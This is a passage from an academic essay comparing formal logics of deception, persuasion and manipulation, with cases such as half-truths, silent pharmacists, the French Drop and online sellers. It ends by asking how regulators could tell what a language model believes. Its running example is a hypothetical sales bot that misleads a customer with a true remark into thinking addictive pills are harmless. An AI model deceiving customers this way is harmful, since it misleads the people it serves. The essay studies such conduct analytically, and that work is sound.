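In words, i believes σ, doesn't communicate it to j, and intends j not to believe it. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who doesn't mention a criminal record. They note that withholding can also be innocent, as when a burglar demands to know where your valuables are and you don't tell him. Following Carson, they distinguish withholding information, which is only failing to offer it, from concealing it, which means doing something to hide it. BIC can't express this difference because its only acts are communications. Ann withholds the pills' location from John and also conceals it by moving them, but the formula is the same for both.

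A half-truth is more complicated. In Sakama and colleagues' example, a man who wants to marry his girlfriend tells her that he has found a permanent job. This is true, and he hopes she will conclude that he has a stable income. He doesn't mention that the company is almost bankrupt. Let σ be the true statement and δ the false conclusion. Then i tells j a half-truth when all of these hold:

- Cᵢⱼσ ∧ Bᵢσ ∧ IᵢBⱼσ: i sincerely tells j that σ, and intends j to believe it.
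- Bᵢ¬δ ∧ ¬Cᵢⱼ¬δ: i believes that δ is false, and doesn't say so.
- BᵢBⱼ(σ → δ): i believes that j accepts "if σ, then δ".
- IᵢBⱼδ ∧ ¬BᵢBⱼδ: i intends j to believe δ, and doesn't believe that j already does.

Lies and half-truths both imply withholding. A speaker withholds ¬σ by believing it, not communicating it, and intending the hearer not to believe it. Someone who lies that σ believes ¬σ and, by axiom D, doesn't also communicate ¬σ. The liar intends the hearer to believe σ, and therefore not to believe ¬σ, since a consistent hearer doesn't believe both. Someone who tells a half-truth withholds ¬δ for the same reasons, except that the speaker's not communicating ¬δ follows directly from the definition of a half-truth.

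The half-truth formula has the same problem with time as BIC's lie with an objective. Under this formula, nobody can tell a half-truth while expecting the hearer to believe the true half. Everyone in BIC believes every tautology and knows that others do, so the formula rules out misleading with a tautology, which Sakama and colleagues say is possible.

They also say that two half-truths aimed at the same false conclusion need not add up to a half-truth, because the hearer might not draw the conclusion from both statements together. That is sensible, but in BIC the two always do add up, because an ordinary conditional stays true when another condition is added to its "if" part. In BIC, anyone who accepts "if he has a permanent job, he has a stable income" also accepts "if he has a permanent job *and the company is almost bankrupt*, he has a stable income". Real hearers reason by default. They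 conclude that Tweety can fly when they hear that Tweety is a bird, and withdraw that conclusion when they hear that Tweety is a penguin.

An earlier definition by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, which Heidenreich reviews, comes closer to this. It replaces σ → δ with

(σ ∧ ¬Bⱼ¬δ) → δ

so the hearer concludes δ from σ unless she believes that δ is false. The speaker must also believe that she doesn't. If the man mentions the bankruptcy and expects his girlfriend to see what it means for his income, he no longer meets the definition. They first called this deception, and Sakama later relabelled it as half-truth. Heidenreich approves of the change, because nothing in the formula says that the hearer ends up deceived. In BIC with the causal connective ⇒, deception by half-truth also requires that the half-truth result in Bⱼδ, and deception by withholding σ requires that it result in Bⱼ¬σ. Mere ignorance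 is not enough, so the last two rows of the table drop out.

These definitions don't cover one kind of truthful deception, the double bluff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Pavel says that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, because Pavel only said Pinsk to make him believe Minsk, when he really is going to Pinsk. If Pavel did intend this, he made a true statement in order to have it disbelieved. The statement isn't a half-truth, because he doesn't intend Trofim to believe it, and he isn't withholding it, because he has communicated it. BIC classifies it as sincere communication.

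Sakama and colleagues rank half-truths as the least bad form of dishonesty, followed by withholding, bullshit and lying. They say an agent should never use a worse form if a better one would achieve the same objective. Taken literally, an agent can't follow this rule by telling a half-truth instead of withholding information, because every half-truth withholds something. The formal version forbids only withholding the sentence that the half-truth would state. Sakama and colleagues also argue that an agent caught telling half-truths can perhaps still be trusted not to lie. But this doesn't show that its victims are any better off, since John is misled just as badly by "nobody has complained" as by "they are harmless". In *The morality of deception*, Lycan finds no good argument that lying is worse, other things being equal, than deceiving someone by implication.

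### EVAL and the misleading truth

Bonnet and colleagues say that they don't explicitly model deception by telling the truth, because persuasion already covers it. That is right about the sentence the speaker utters. If the bot gets John to believe that nobody has complained, it has persuaded him of something true. But EVAL's definition of deceiving applies to any claim that a persuader believes false, and it doesn't mention a message. So one can ask whether the bot also deceives John about the *pills*. It does:

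1. John has no opinion about the pills, but he believes that if the bot says nobody has complained, they are harmless, because addictive pills would have led to complaints. He finds it plausible that the bot will say this.
2. When the bot says it, the worlds where it keeps quiet drop out. The pills are harmless in all the worlds John still finds plausible, so he believes that they are harmless.
3. If the bot had kept quiet, he would still have had no opinion. The bot has therefore deliberatively seen to it that he believes they are harmless.
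4. The bot knows all this, so it persuades him that they are harmless.
5. The bot knows that they are addictive, so it deceives him.

None of these steps depends on whether the bot's remark is true. The model is the earlier four-world one, in which the bot recommended the drug, with one action renamed. An action in EVAL is only a name, so a lie and a misleading truth with the same effect are the same act.

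Bonnet and colleagues' own proof for the running example relies on a similar theorem, by which i sees to it that j believes φ if j believes that i's action indicates φ and knows that i is doing it. Step 2 doesn't need the second premise, because everyone in EVAL observes what has just happened.

EVAL also handles Pavel's double bluff better than BIC does. Under EVAL, Pavel deceives Trofim about where he is going if he knows that Trofim will take "Pinsk" as a sign that Pavel is going to Minsk, and that Trofim wouldn't otherwise have thought so. EVAL's messages have no content, which is an advantage here.

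### EVAL and silence

Doing nothing is also an action in EVAL, so an agent can persuade by doing nothing. Suppose John takes the addictive pills to the counter, and another person who knows they are addictive can either warn him or say nothing. The table describes two versions of this case. In the first, the other person is a pharmacist. John has no opinion about the pills but trusts her to warn him if they are addictive. In the second, the other person is a stranger in the queue. John is already convinced that the pills are harmless and is certain that nobody will say anything.

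| World | Pills | The other person | Plausible to John, with the pharmacist | Plausible to John, with the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (actual) | Addictive | Says nothing | No | No |
| A2 | Addictive | Warns him | Yes | No |
| H1 | Harmless | Says nothing | Yes | Yes |
| H2 | Harmless | Warns him | No | No |

If the pharmacist says nothing, her silence rules out A2 and leaves H1 as the only plausible world, so John comes to believe that the pills are harmless. If she had warned him, he would have believed that they were addictive. Her silence therefore guarantees an avoidable false belief. She knows this and knows that the belief is false, so she deceives him.

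The stranger's silence leaves John's belief unchanged. A warning would have ruled out H1, his only plausible world. EVAL's reset would then have made both A2 and H2 plausible and left him with no opinion. So the stranger, too, guarantees that John holds a false belief he could have lost, and deceives him by EVAL's definition. If the stranger expects John to get addicted unless someone speaks up, the deception is *malevolent*. It would still be malevolent if the definition also considered what happens when John doesn't hold the false belief, because the stranger expects him to be fine in that case.

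This counts too many cases as deception. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. John got his belief from somewhere else, and the stranger, who may just be shy, did nothing to cause it. EVAL can't distinguish causing a belief from failing to remove one, because its agency operator treats both the same way.

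Small changes to the example also give strange results. Suppose John thinks that a busybody might well warn him off harmless pills, so that H2 is also plausible to him. A warning then wouldn't surprise him or change his belief that the pills are harmless. The stranger's silence makes no difference, so it doesn't count as deception. Or suppose two strangers in the queue know about the pills, and a warning from either would shake John's belief. Neither one's silence guarantees that he keeps his belief, because the other could still speak, so neither counts as deceiving him, although a single silent stranger would.

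### Who has a duty to speak?

The pharmacist, unlike the stranger, ought to say something. Sakama and colleagues quote Carson's view that withholding information is wrong if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation that one will provide it. They add that BIC can't express any of these. EVAL has no operator for obligation either.

It can express one kind of expectation, though. In the pharmacist version, John believes that she will speak if the pills are addictive, so he takes her silence as a sign that they aren't. In the stranger version, he takes no notice of the silence. One could therefore count silence as deception only if it gives the victim a *new* false belief. This gives the right answer in both versions and also suits cases where silence works as a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Californian case, *People v. Meza* (1987),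 in which a prospective juror didn't speak or raise his hand in response to questions. The court took this as a negative answer, and he was found guilty of perjury. Such a juror is also lying according to BIC, because it allows communication without words.

But the condition fails if John tells the pharmacist he is glad the pills aren't addictive and she sells them to him without replying. Her silence gives him no new belief, yet she seems to deceive him if anyone does. Only her job now distinguishes her from the stranger.

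Capturing that would require an obligation operator, like the one in Firozabadi, Tan and Lee's logic of fraud. An agent who does nothing would then deceive only if they ought to have done something that would have prevented or removed the false belief. This separates the pharmacist from the stranger, but it makes the definition less useful to the regulators whom Bonnet and colleagues want to help. Regulators couldn't decide whether to make sellers disclose addictive ingredients by asking whether silent sellers deceive, because the answer would depend on whether sellers already had that duty. If an industry lobbied successfully against disclosure, its silence would not count as deception under this definition.

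The alternative is to keep the broad definition of deception and use duties only to decide which deceptions are wrong. The stranger then deceives John blamelessly, which still sounds odd. According to the National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), people are more likely to attach moral significance to deception by commission than by omission. Lycan accepts that silence sometimes deceives and is sometimes wrong, but sees a large and principled break on the scale from lying to not disclosing, and EVAL has nothing that corresponds to it.

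### The coin in the wrong hand

Magicians mostly deceive by what they do, and the first psychologists to study deception took conjuring as their model, according to the National Academies. In *Beyond the Spell*, Icard and Fervari present a logic of misdirection and test it on the French Drop, a trick in which the magician seems to pass a coin from her left hand to her right but keeps it in her left.

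EVAL can't describe this trick properly, because its agents are never wrong about which action has just occurred. Dynamic epistemic logic can, since spectators' arrows may lead from a fake pass to a real one. Icard and Fervari also model what people see. Let *r* be "the coin is in the right hand" and *l* "the coin is in the left hand". The basic sentence oⱼ*r* means that j observes the coin in the right hand, and oⱼ¬*r* means that j observes that it isn't there. They can't both be true, but both can be false, for example if j isn't looking.

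Magicians describe misdirection as deflecting attention. Icard and Fervari's sentences about what an agent observes don't represent attention, although the idea for them comes from a logic of attention. In their sense, someone lost in thought at a window may observe a passing car without attending to it or forming any belief about it. Observations can also be false, as in an illusion.

The logic has four kinds of action, since telling and showing can each be truthful or untruthful. For the fake pass, the magician untruthfully shows *r* ∧ ¬*l*. She can do this only if the coin is in her left hand and she sees it there. The action makes oⱼ*r* and oⱼ¬*l* true for each spectator j, and in every world they now consider possible, the coin has really moved. So they believe that it is in her right hand and that she sees it there too. In Icard and Fervari's model, the spectators observe something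 false, rather than drawing a false conclusion from true things they see, such as one hand closing and moving away.

Then the magician opens her left hand and shows them the coin. Icard and Fervari say that the spectators' beliefs are now correct, but by their definitions the spectators believe everything. A world that the spectators consider possible can remain so after a truthful showing only if the magician does not observe the opposite there. After the fake pass, she observes the opposite in all of those worlds, because the spectators think that she also sees the coin in her right hand. The showing therefore rules out all of those worlds, which leaves the spectators in the same state as the credulous hearer whom the bot contradicts. Icard and Fervari accept that updates in their logic can make beliefs inconsistent, and call this a standard feature of dynamic epistemic logic, but it is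 awkward in this example because the reveal is the point of the trick.

The same problem affects their definition of dissimulation, or hiding the truth. Agent i verbally dissimulates *p* to j if i believes *p*, j believes ¬*p*, and j would stop believing ¬*p* if i truthfully told j that *p*. But telling j something that contradicts j's beliefs makes j believe everything, including ¬*p*. The last condition therefore always fails when the others hold, so nobody can verbally dissimulate anything. In a theorem about dissimulation, Icard and Fervari add a clause that sets aside such inconsistent beliefs. With this clause in the definition, the last condition always holds, so i dissimulates *p* whenever i believes *p* and j believes the opposite, even if i has just tried to convince j that *p*.

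The visual half of the definition has a similar fault. Its last condition, that j would not still observe ¬*p* after i truthfully showed j that *p*, is always true, so the definition requires only that i observes *p* and j observes ¬*p*. A stagehand who can see from the wings that the coin is in the magician's left hand therefore counts as hiding it from the audience, just as the magician does and like the silent stranger in the queue.

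Still, observation is worth representing separately from belief. Another magician in the audience sees the coin seem to pass but believes that it is still in the left hand. A logic with only a belief operator can express what she believes, but not that the coin looks to her as if it had moved. Icard and Fervari's four actions can't produce this state, because every spectator falls for the fake pass. The full logic can, if her arrow leads from the fake pass to itself. However, Icard and Fervari define "epistemic observation", which is meant to combine seeing with believing, as observing *r* and believing that one observes *r*. The magician in the audience meets this definition although she doesn't believe *r*.

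Plain distraction needs an action outside the four. Suppose the seller keeps John talking while holding a thumb over the warning on the packet. John observes neither that the packet has a warning nor that it has none, so both observation sentences are false. Untruthful showing can't model this, because it always replaces what someone sees with the opposite. The full logic allows an action that makes both sentences false, which a modeller could use here. If John already thought the pills were harmless, his beliefs about them stay the same, so comparing his beliefs before and after would not reveal that the seller had done anything.

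## Is a foreseen false belief the same as an intended one?

A geography teacher hangs up a flat map of the world to show her class where Greenland is. She knows the children will also conclude that Greenland is about as big as Africa, although Africa is about fourteen times as big. She would rather they didn't, but the globe is in another building and she doesn't bother to fetch it.

By EVAL's definition, she has deceived the class about the size of Greenland, though most people would probably call her lazy rather than deceptive. She knows that the map guarantees the false belief, that the globe would have avoided it, and that the belief is false.

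The reason is that Bonnet and colleagues call persuasion intentional but require only that the persuader know its effect. They even remark that they assume nothing about the persuader's intention, and their formula does come down to foresight:

Persuades(i, j, φ) ↔ Kpostᵢ X Bⱼφ ∧ Kpostᵢ ¬□X Bⱼφ

Agent i persuades j of φ exactly when i knows ex post (given its choice) that j will believe φ and that this was not inevitable. Persuasion implies this knowledge because whatever i guarantees comes about. The knowledge implies persuasion because agents in EVAL know something ex post only if their own choice guarantees it.

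EVAL therefore counts an agent as having persuaded someone of every avoidable belief that the agent foresees. No flat map gets both the shapes and the sizes of countries right, so if the teacher switched to a map with correct sizes, the children would form false beliefs about shapes. Each of these false beliefs is avoidable, so under EVAL she deceives the class whichever map she uses.

Relying on foresight has some merit, because a company whose own trials show that its packaging misleads people shouldn't escape blame by saying it only wanted to sell the product. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a legal distinction between direct intent, which covers only the results an agent wants, and indirect intent, which also covers their almost certain side effects. EVAL's persuasion resembles indirect intent, but it doesn't require the persuader to want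 anything.

### Intending whatever follows

BIC has an operator for intention, so it can describe the teacher better. She can intend the children to believe that Greenland lies off Canada without intending them to be wrong about its size, even if she is sure that they will be. No axiom of BIC turns an expected result into an intended one. *Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025) repeats a classic example of this difference, in which someone goes to the dentist to get a tooth filled and knows that it will hurt, but doesn't intend to be in pain.

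BIC has trouble with logical consequences instead. Suppose a seller tells a customer that his painkillers, sleeping tablets and cough syrup are all harmless. He believes none of them are, and he only wants to sell the painkillers. If he intends her to believe the whole claim, BIC implies that he also intends her to believe that the cough syrup is harmless, because anyone who believes the whole claim believes each part. By the same rules, everyone in BIC intends every logical truth, so he also intends that the cough syrup either is or isn't harmless.

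Logicians usually defend such rules for belief by saying that they describe an ideal reasoner. Khaitovich and Özgün reply that this defence doesn't work for intention, because even an ideal reasoner needn't intend everything that follows from what she intends. Still, the rules cause only a limited problem for BIC's account of lying. They attribute further lies to someone who is already lying, but they can't make an honest speaker count as a liar, because a speaker who believes a claim also believes everything that follows from it.

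### Deliberate effects

*A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2020) proposes KBE, a logic that separates what an agent deliberately brings about from the other results of its actions. A year later, Leturc, Bonnet and two colleagues presented EVAL, which returned to the kind of operator KBE was meant to replace.

Leturc and Bonnet argue against "sees to it that" with the example of a driver who deliberately crashes his car to collect the insurance, and someone on the road dies in the crash. The death was not inevitable, so under [i dstit] the driver deliberatively sees to it that this person dies. Leturc and Bonnet hold that he deliberately crashed the car but did not deliberately kill anyone. They also object that the operator doesn't require the driver to know what he is doing. EVAL adds Kpostᵢ, which addresses this objection, but if the driver knew that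 the crash would kill someone, EVAL still can't separate the death from the crash.

KBE has the usual operators for knowledge and belief and two for action. Eᵢφ means that i's actions lead to φ, even as a side effect, while Eᵈᵢφ means that i brings about φ deliberately. Eᵢ is defined using arrows between worlds, like the operators of BIC. These arrows cause the trouble with consequences, because if φ is true in every world they reach, so is everything that follows from φ.

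Leturc and Bonnet therefore use *neighbourhood semantics* for deliberate effects. At each world, every agent has a list of sets of worlds, and Eᵈᵢφ is true if the set of worlds where φ is true is on i's list. The driver's list can contain the set of worlds where the car crashes and leave out the set where somebody dies. The main rules are these:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Eᵈᵢφ → Eᵢφ | Deliberate effects really do result from i's actions |
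| Eᵈᵢφ ∧ Eᵈᵢψ → Eᵈᵢ(φ ∧ ψ) | Two deliberate effects together are also a deliberate effect |
| ¬Eᵈᵢ⊤ | Nobody deliberately brings about a logical truth |
| Eᵈᵢφ → KᵢEᵈᵢφ and ¬Eᵈᵢφ → Kᵢ¬Eᵈᵢφ | Agents know what they do and don't deliberately bring about |
| If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, so are Eᵈᵢφ and Eᵈᵢψ | The wording of an effect makes no difference |

Most of this comes from an older logic of "bringing it about that" (BIAT). *Non-normal modalities in variants of Linear Logic* (2015) gives it four principles: whatever an agent brings about is true, no agent brings about a tautology, and the rules for combined and equivalent effects are the same as in KBE. Leturc and Bonnet add that agents know their own deliberate effects. They do not assume that agents always know when they don't know something, because they also want to model human beings, as a later version of their work, *Reasoning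 about manipulation in multi-agent systems* (2022), explains.

The rule for combined effects doesn't work in reverse. Leturc and Bonnet's example is that someone who deliberately eats a hazelnut cake does not deliberately eat the dough and the hazelnuts independently. There is also a technical reason:

1. Any sentence φ is equivalent to "φ and ⊤", where ⊤ is a logical truth.
2. So if Eᵈᵢφ is true, Eᵈᵢ(φ ∧ ⊤) is true too.
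3. If one could split combined effects, Eᵈᵢ⊤ would follow, and KBE rules that out.

With a splitting rule, then, nobody could deliberately bring about anything.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion in KBE

Leturc and Bonnet define manipulation as deliberately getting a victim to do something while making sure to conceal this from them. They build this and the related definitions from deliberate effects. In each formula below, ψ may be any sentence from Σ, a finite set of sentences that the agents can reason about.

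| Name | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Eᵈᵢ(Bⱼφ ∧ ψ) | i deliberately makes j believe φ |
| Credible lie | Bᵢ¬φ ∧ Eᵈᵢ(Bⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼBᵢ¬φ ∧ ψ) | i also believes φ is false, and keeps j from knowing this |
| Source concealment | Eᵈᵢ(Bⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼEᵈᵢBⱼφ ∧ ψ) | i makes j believe φ, and keeps j from knowing that i did so deliberately |
| Manipulation | Eᵈᵢ(Eⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼEᵈᵢEⱼφ ∧ ψ) | i gets j to bring about φ, and keeps j from knowing that i did so deliberately |
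| Coercion | Eᵈᵢ(Eᵈⱼφ ∧ KⱼEᵈᵢEᵈⱼφ ∧ ψ) | i gets j to bring about φ deliberately, and makes sure j knows this |

Leturc and Bonnet define two kinds of deception, credible lies and source concealment. A credible lie doesn't require a statement, so Kant's example of packing a bag to make others think you are leaving on a trip counts as one.

The formula for manipulation is one of eight, which differ in whether the victim acts deliberately, whether the manipulator makes the victim do something or stops the victim from doing it, and whether the concealment concerns what the victim knows or believes. An example of stopping the victim is an eclipse attack, in which a hacker cuts a computer off from the rest of its network without the computer detecting it.

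The extra sentence ψ is needed because having a combined effect on an agent's list doesn't put each part on the list separately. If the list contains only "John believes φ and is in a good mood", the agent should still count as having persuaded John of φ. But ψ also makes some side effects count as persuasion. Suppose the teacher's list contains only "the class knows where Greenland is", and the children are wrong about its size in every world of the model where they know where it is. Then "they are wrong about its size and know where it is" is true in exactly the same worlds as "they know where it is", so it is on her list too, and she counts as having persuaded them of the wrong size after all.

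She is cleared only if the model contains a world where the children learn the location without making the mistake, perhaps from the globe. No such world can exist if the false belief follows logically from the intended one. The seller in KBE therefore persuades his customer that the cough syrup is harmless, much as in BIC, provided Σ contains the relevant sentences.

Leturc and Bonnet also prove a version of the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself:

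(EᵈᵢEⱼφ ∨ EᵈᵢEᵈⱼφ) → Eᵢφ

If i deliberately gets j to bring about φ, then i's actions lead to j's bringing about φ, and so they lead to φ. Leturc and Bonnet conclude that a manipulator bears some responsibility for a victim's illegal acts. But the formula ends with Eᵢ, not Eᵈᵢ. It shows only that a gang boss's actions led to the burglary he ordered, as the driver's actions led to the death on the road. KBE doesn't imply that the boss deliberately brought the burglary about, which a prosecutor would want to establish.

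### A seller and a customer

Leturc and Bonnet's main example is an online sale. The seller tells the customer that he can trust the seller about the product's quality, won't find a better one, and is free to check for himself. (Psychologists have found that "you are free to" can make people more likely to comply.) The model has four worlds:

| World | What happens | What the customer can't rule out | Sets on the seller's list |
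|---|---|---|---|
| w | The customer trusts the seller and buys; the seller built up this trust to get the sale | w, v | All seven sets that contain w but not all four worlds |
| v | The customer trusts the seller and buys; the seller wasn't deliberately influencing him to buy | w, v | {v}, {w,v} |
| u | The customer buys without trusting the seller, and knows that the seller meant him to buy | u | {u}, {w,u,v} |
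| a | The customer neither trusts the seller nor buys | a | {w,a} |

The customer buys at w, u and v, and does so deliberately. (As printed, the arrows for his actions at a lead only to the other three worlds. The calculations need an arrow from a to itself, because otherwise his actions would lead to a purchase that he doesn't make.)

At w, the seller manipulates him:

1. The set of worlds where the customer buys, {w,u,v}, is on the seller's list at w and u. So at these worlds the seller deliberately gets him to buy.
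2. The customer knows this only at u. At w he can't rule out v, where the seller isn't doing it.
3. He buys without knowing it at w and v. The set {w,v} is on the seller's list at w, so this combination is a deliberate effect there.

The seller coerces the customer at u. World u is the only one where the customer deliberately buys and knows that the seller deliberately got him to do so, and {u} is on the seller's list at u.

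Calling this coercion is odd, since nobody has threatened the customer. Leturc and Bonnet describe coercion as influence through pressure and give the example of a robber with a gun, but their formula doesn't include pressure. Someone who says "Please buy a raffle ticket, I only have ten left" also satisfies it if the request works. KBE can't easily exclude such cases, because it represents neither the customer's other options nor how much he would dislike them. EVAL represents both, so one could use it to define coercion as making every alternative bad for the victim.

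The problem at v is more serious. The seller there is supposed to be innocent, but he satisfies the formula for manipulation. The set {w,v} is on his list at v because he wants to be trusted, and the customer trusts him in exactly these worlds. But these are also the worlds where the customer buys without knowing that the seller deliberately got him to. Since the operator depends only on sets of worlds, it treats the two propositions as the same. In this model, the seller therefore manipulates the customer into buying without deliberately getting him to buy.

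To keep the example readable, Leturc and Bonnet left out a world where the customer trusts the seller and doesn't buy. Adding it would separate the two sets, but the formula would still apply to the seller. The set {v} is also on his list, and ψ may be the sentence "the seller does not deliberately get the customer to buy". The formula then holds *because* he isn't doing what it describes.

A simple repair is to require the two halves separately:

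EᵈᵢEⱼφ ∧ Eᵈᵢ¬KⱼEᵈᵢEⱼφ

The seller must now deliberately get the customer to buy and deliberately keep him from knowing it. This condition is still true at w but is false at v. Leturc and Bonnet list the same two components before combining them.

Khaitovich and Özgün would trace part of the problem to the rule for equivalent sentences, which they argue a logic of intention must also give up. In one of their examples, a treatment gives a patient a 50 percent chance of keeping his teeth. He intends to save his teeth with a 50 percent chance, but he doesn't intend to lose them with a 50 percent chance, although he knows that the two are equivalent. In another, a citizen intends to pay her taxes in a country where the monarch always spends them on ceremonies, but she doesn't intend to pay for ceremonies.

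The taxpayer isn't a decisive case against KBE, because a modeller can add a world where the monarch breaks with custom. Adding a world doesn't help with the patient, because neither description of his chances can be true without the other. Khaitovich and Özgün explain both cases by what the agent controls. The patient can reduce the risk by accepting treatment, but can do nothing about the risk that remains. In their own logic, an agent can intend only what bears on the agent's decision problem, and what a sentence is about also matters. "The customer trusts me" and "the customer buys without knowing my plan" are about different things, so a logic of this kind could distinguish them.

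### Does deception have to be secret?

KBE and EVAL each count some cases as deception that the other does not, because KBE's source concealment requires no falsehood and EVAL's deception requires no concealment. If someone sends John an anonymous letter truthfully warning him that his pills are addictive, and deliberately keeps him from knowing who convinced him, this is source concealment, which Leturc and Bonnet count as deception. Their example is traders who spread rumours to move a share price, but the formula also covers whistleblowers. EVAL's definition gives the better answer for the letter, since the sender believes the warning.

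KBE handles a school debate better than EVAL does. Ann is assigned the side she disagrees with, says openly that she disagrees, and argues so well that John comes to agree with it. If she knew that she would convince him, she has deceived him by EVAL's definition. But John knows what Ann thinks and what she was trying to do, so by KBE's definitions she has only persuaded him.

| Case | Deception in EVAL? | Deception in KBE? |
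|---|---|---|
| The bot hides that it believes the pills are addictive | Yes | Yes, a credible lie |
| The teacher uses the misleading map | Yes | No, if the mistake isn't among her deliberate effects |
| An anonymous letter truthfully warns John | No | Yes, source concealment |
| Ann openly argues for a view she rejects | Yes | No |

Requiring both disbelief and concealment would exclude the last two cases. KBE's credible lie already requires both, and it would be better as the only definition of deception than as one of two kinds.

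Concealment also separates manipulation from coercion. In KBE, nobody can deliberately coerce someone into an action while also manipulating them into it by hiding who is behind it, because the two deliberate effects would contradict each other. A robber with a toy gun can still coerce his victim and lie about the gun, because he hides that the gun is fake, not that he is behind the threat.

*Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) also treats manipulation as hidden influence, but doesn't require the concealment to be deliberate. It includes manipulators who aim at an outcome and neglect to consider whether their influence is hidden, such as an advertiser who tests thousands of messages and keeps whichever sells best. By KBE's definition, this advertiser manipulates customers only if their ignorance is one of the advertiser's deliberate effects.

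### An advertisement that hides nothing

According to *The Ethics of Manipulation*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is much more agreement that manipulation undermines consent than about how to recognize manipulation. In *Manipulation and Deception*, Cohen (2017) rejects secrecy as the test for manipulation because people often manipulate each other's emotions openly, sometimes with the other person's cooperation. Cohen defines manipulation as intentionally influencing someone in a predictable direction by means that compromise good judgment.

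Cohen uses this to separate two ways of causing a false belief. A deceiver gives someone false information but leaves their judgment working normally, while a manipulator makes the judgment itself work badly and may not communicate anything false. In one of Cohen's examples, a company makes its tranquillizers blue because people associate blue with calm, and customers wrongly come to believe the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. In another, two shops charge three percent more for paying by card. One calls this a surcharge and the other advertises a discount for cash, and most people wrongly conclude that the second shop is cheaper. Cohen says the company and the second shopkeeper manipulate their customers without deceiving them.

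Now suppose the company hides nothing. Its advertisement states that the pills contain the same drug as the rival's and are blue because people find blue calming. Customers read this and know that the advertisement got them to buy, but the colour still makes them feel sure that the blue pills are stronger.

- By **Cohen's** account, the company manipulates its customers and does not deceive them.
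- By **EVAL's** definition, it deceives them. It knows that the colour will give them this belief, knows that the belief is false, and could have made the pills orange.
- By **KBE's** definitions, it does not manipulate them, because they know what it is doing. If it printed the explanation to make sure of this, it *coerces* them.

Leturc and Bonnet say that ordinary advertising is only influence, and becomes manipulation when the advertiser hides a technique such as subliminal images. Their formula doesn't quite express this. In the formula, the advertiser hides the fact that he deliberately got the customer to buy, and the technique can't be expressed in KBE. A customer who knows that a film was made to sell him a drink, and that it succeeded, doesn't count as manipulated under this formula, even if he never noticed the subliminal images.

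Neither logic can represent Cohen's distinction, because neither describes how well people reason. Agents in EVAL reason perfectly, so they can form a false belief about the pills only if they already believed something false, such as "if they are blue, they are stronger". In EVAL, the lapse of judgment that Cohen describes becomes a valid inference from a false premise, and the blue pill misleads in the same way as a lie told to a trusting customer.

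I'm not convinced, though, that Cohen's line is as firm as it looks. In Kant's example, packing a bag counts as deceptive because people take it to mean that someone is leaving, while the colour of a pill supposedly means nothing. If drug companies began to use blue for their strongest pills, blue would come to mean strong, and selling a weak blue pill would be deceptive by Cohen's standard. Cohen also argues that choosing the colour can't be deception because it is a legitimate marketing strategy, but that won't help a regulator decide which strategies should be legitimate.

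Cohen has a good answer for the teacher. Someone who lives through an improbable series of events may have to change a few details for anyone to believe the main story. Cohen doesn't count this as deception if some false belief is inevitable, the speaker chooses the least misleading version, and the listeners care about the story more than the details. A teacher who has no globe and picks the best available map is in a similar position. These conditions don't cover a teacher who can't be bothered to fetch the globe, but Cohen would still say that she doesn't deceive her students, because deception requires an intention to cause false beliefs. In his example, Paul tries to make Mary like him and gives her some false beliefs that he didn't intend. Cohen says that Paul manipulates Mary without deceiving her.

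### Who writes the list?

KBE can match Cohen's conclusions about Paul and the teacher, but only if the modeller leaves the false beliefs off their lists of deliberate effects. The logic doesn't determine whether they belong there. It requires only that deliberate effects be real, that the agent know about them, and that the list include their combinations. In the sales example, Leturc and Bonnet themselves wrote down all seven sets for the manipulative seller. A company accused of deceiving its customers could submit a model in which the false belief is a side effect, its accuser could submit one in which it is deliberate, and both models would satisfy KBE's rules.

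Ward and colleagues point out that logics usually treat intention as primitive, and they derive it from an agent's preferences instead. In the simplest version of their test, an agent intended a result if some other action would have been just as good for the agent were that result guaranteed anyway. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He would still want to start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

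The test gives sensible answers for the teacher and the bot. If the children were going to learn where Greenland is without a lesson, she could skip the lesson, so she intended them to learn it. If they were going to get its size wrong even with the globe, she would have no more reason to use the globe, so she did not intend the mistake. Suppose John already has the pills in his basket and only needs to believe that they are harmless. If he were going to believe this without the message, the bot could skip it, so the bot intended the false belief even though its goal was only the sale. The test counts the means to an end as intended, while a hand-written list can easily omit them.

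A person may need several reasons to act. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. If she were guaranteed just the tax saving even when she kept her money, giving would still be better for her. Ward and colleagues therefore test sets of results. They require the smallest set that, if guaranteed, would make keeping the money just as good as giving it, so the charity's unwanted newsletter doesn't count as one of her aims.

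EVAL represents part of what this test needs, namely an agent's options and how good each history is for the agent, but it has no way to keep John's belief fixed while changing what the bot does. The causal models that Ward and colleagues use allow this. They also use numbers to measure how good an outcome is, whereas EVAL has only three values, so two options can get the same value even when the bot prefers one of them.

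## Can these definitions be applied to AI systems and to law?

In the six-world model of the pill sale, a table of the worlds the bot finds plausible determines that it believes the pills are addictive. A regulator who suspects a real sales bot of deceiving customers has no such table. Bonnet and colleagues developed EVAL with automated persuaders and their regulation in mind, but they don't explain how to check whether a program meets the clause BᵢX¬φ, which requires the persuader to believe the claim will be false.

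Reading the code may be enough to identify a simple sales bot's beliefs, but not those of a language model, the kind of program behind most chatbots. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and none of them is labelled as the belief that the pills are addictive.

### How can anyone tell what a language model believes?

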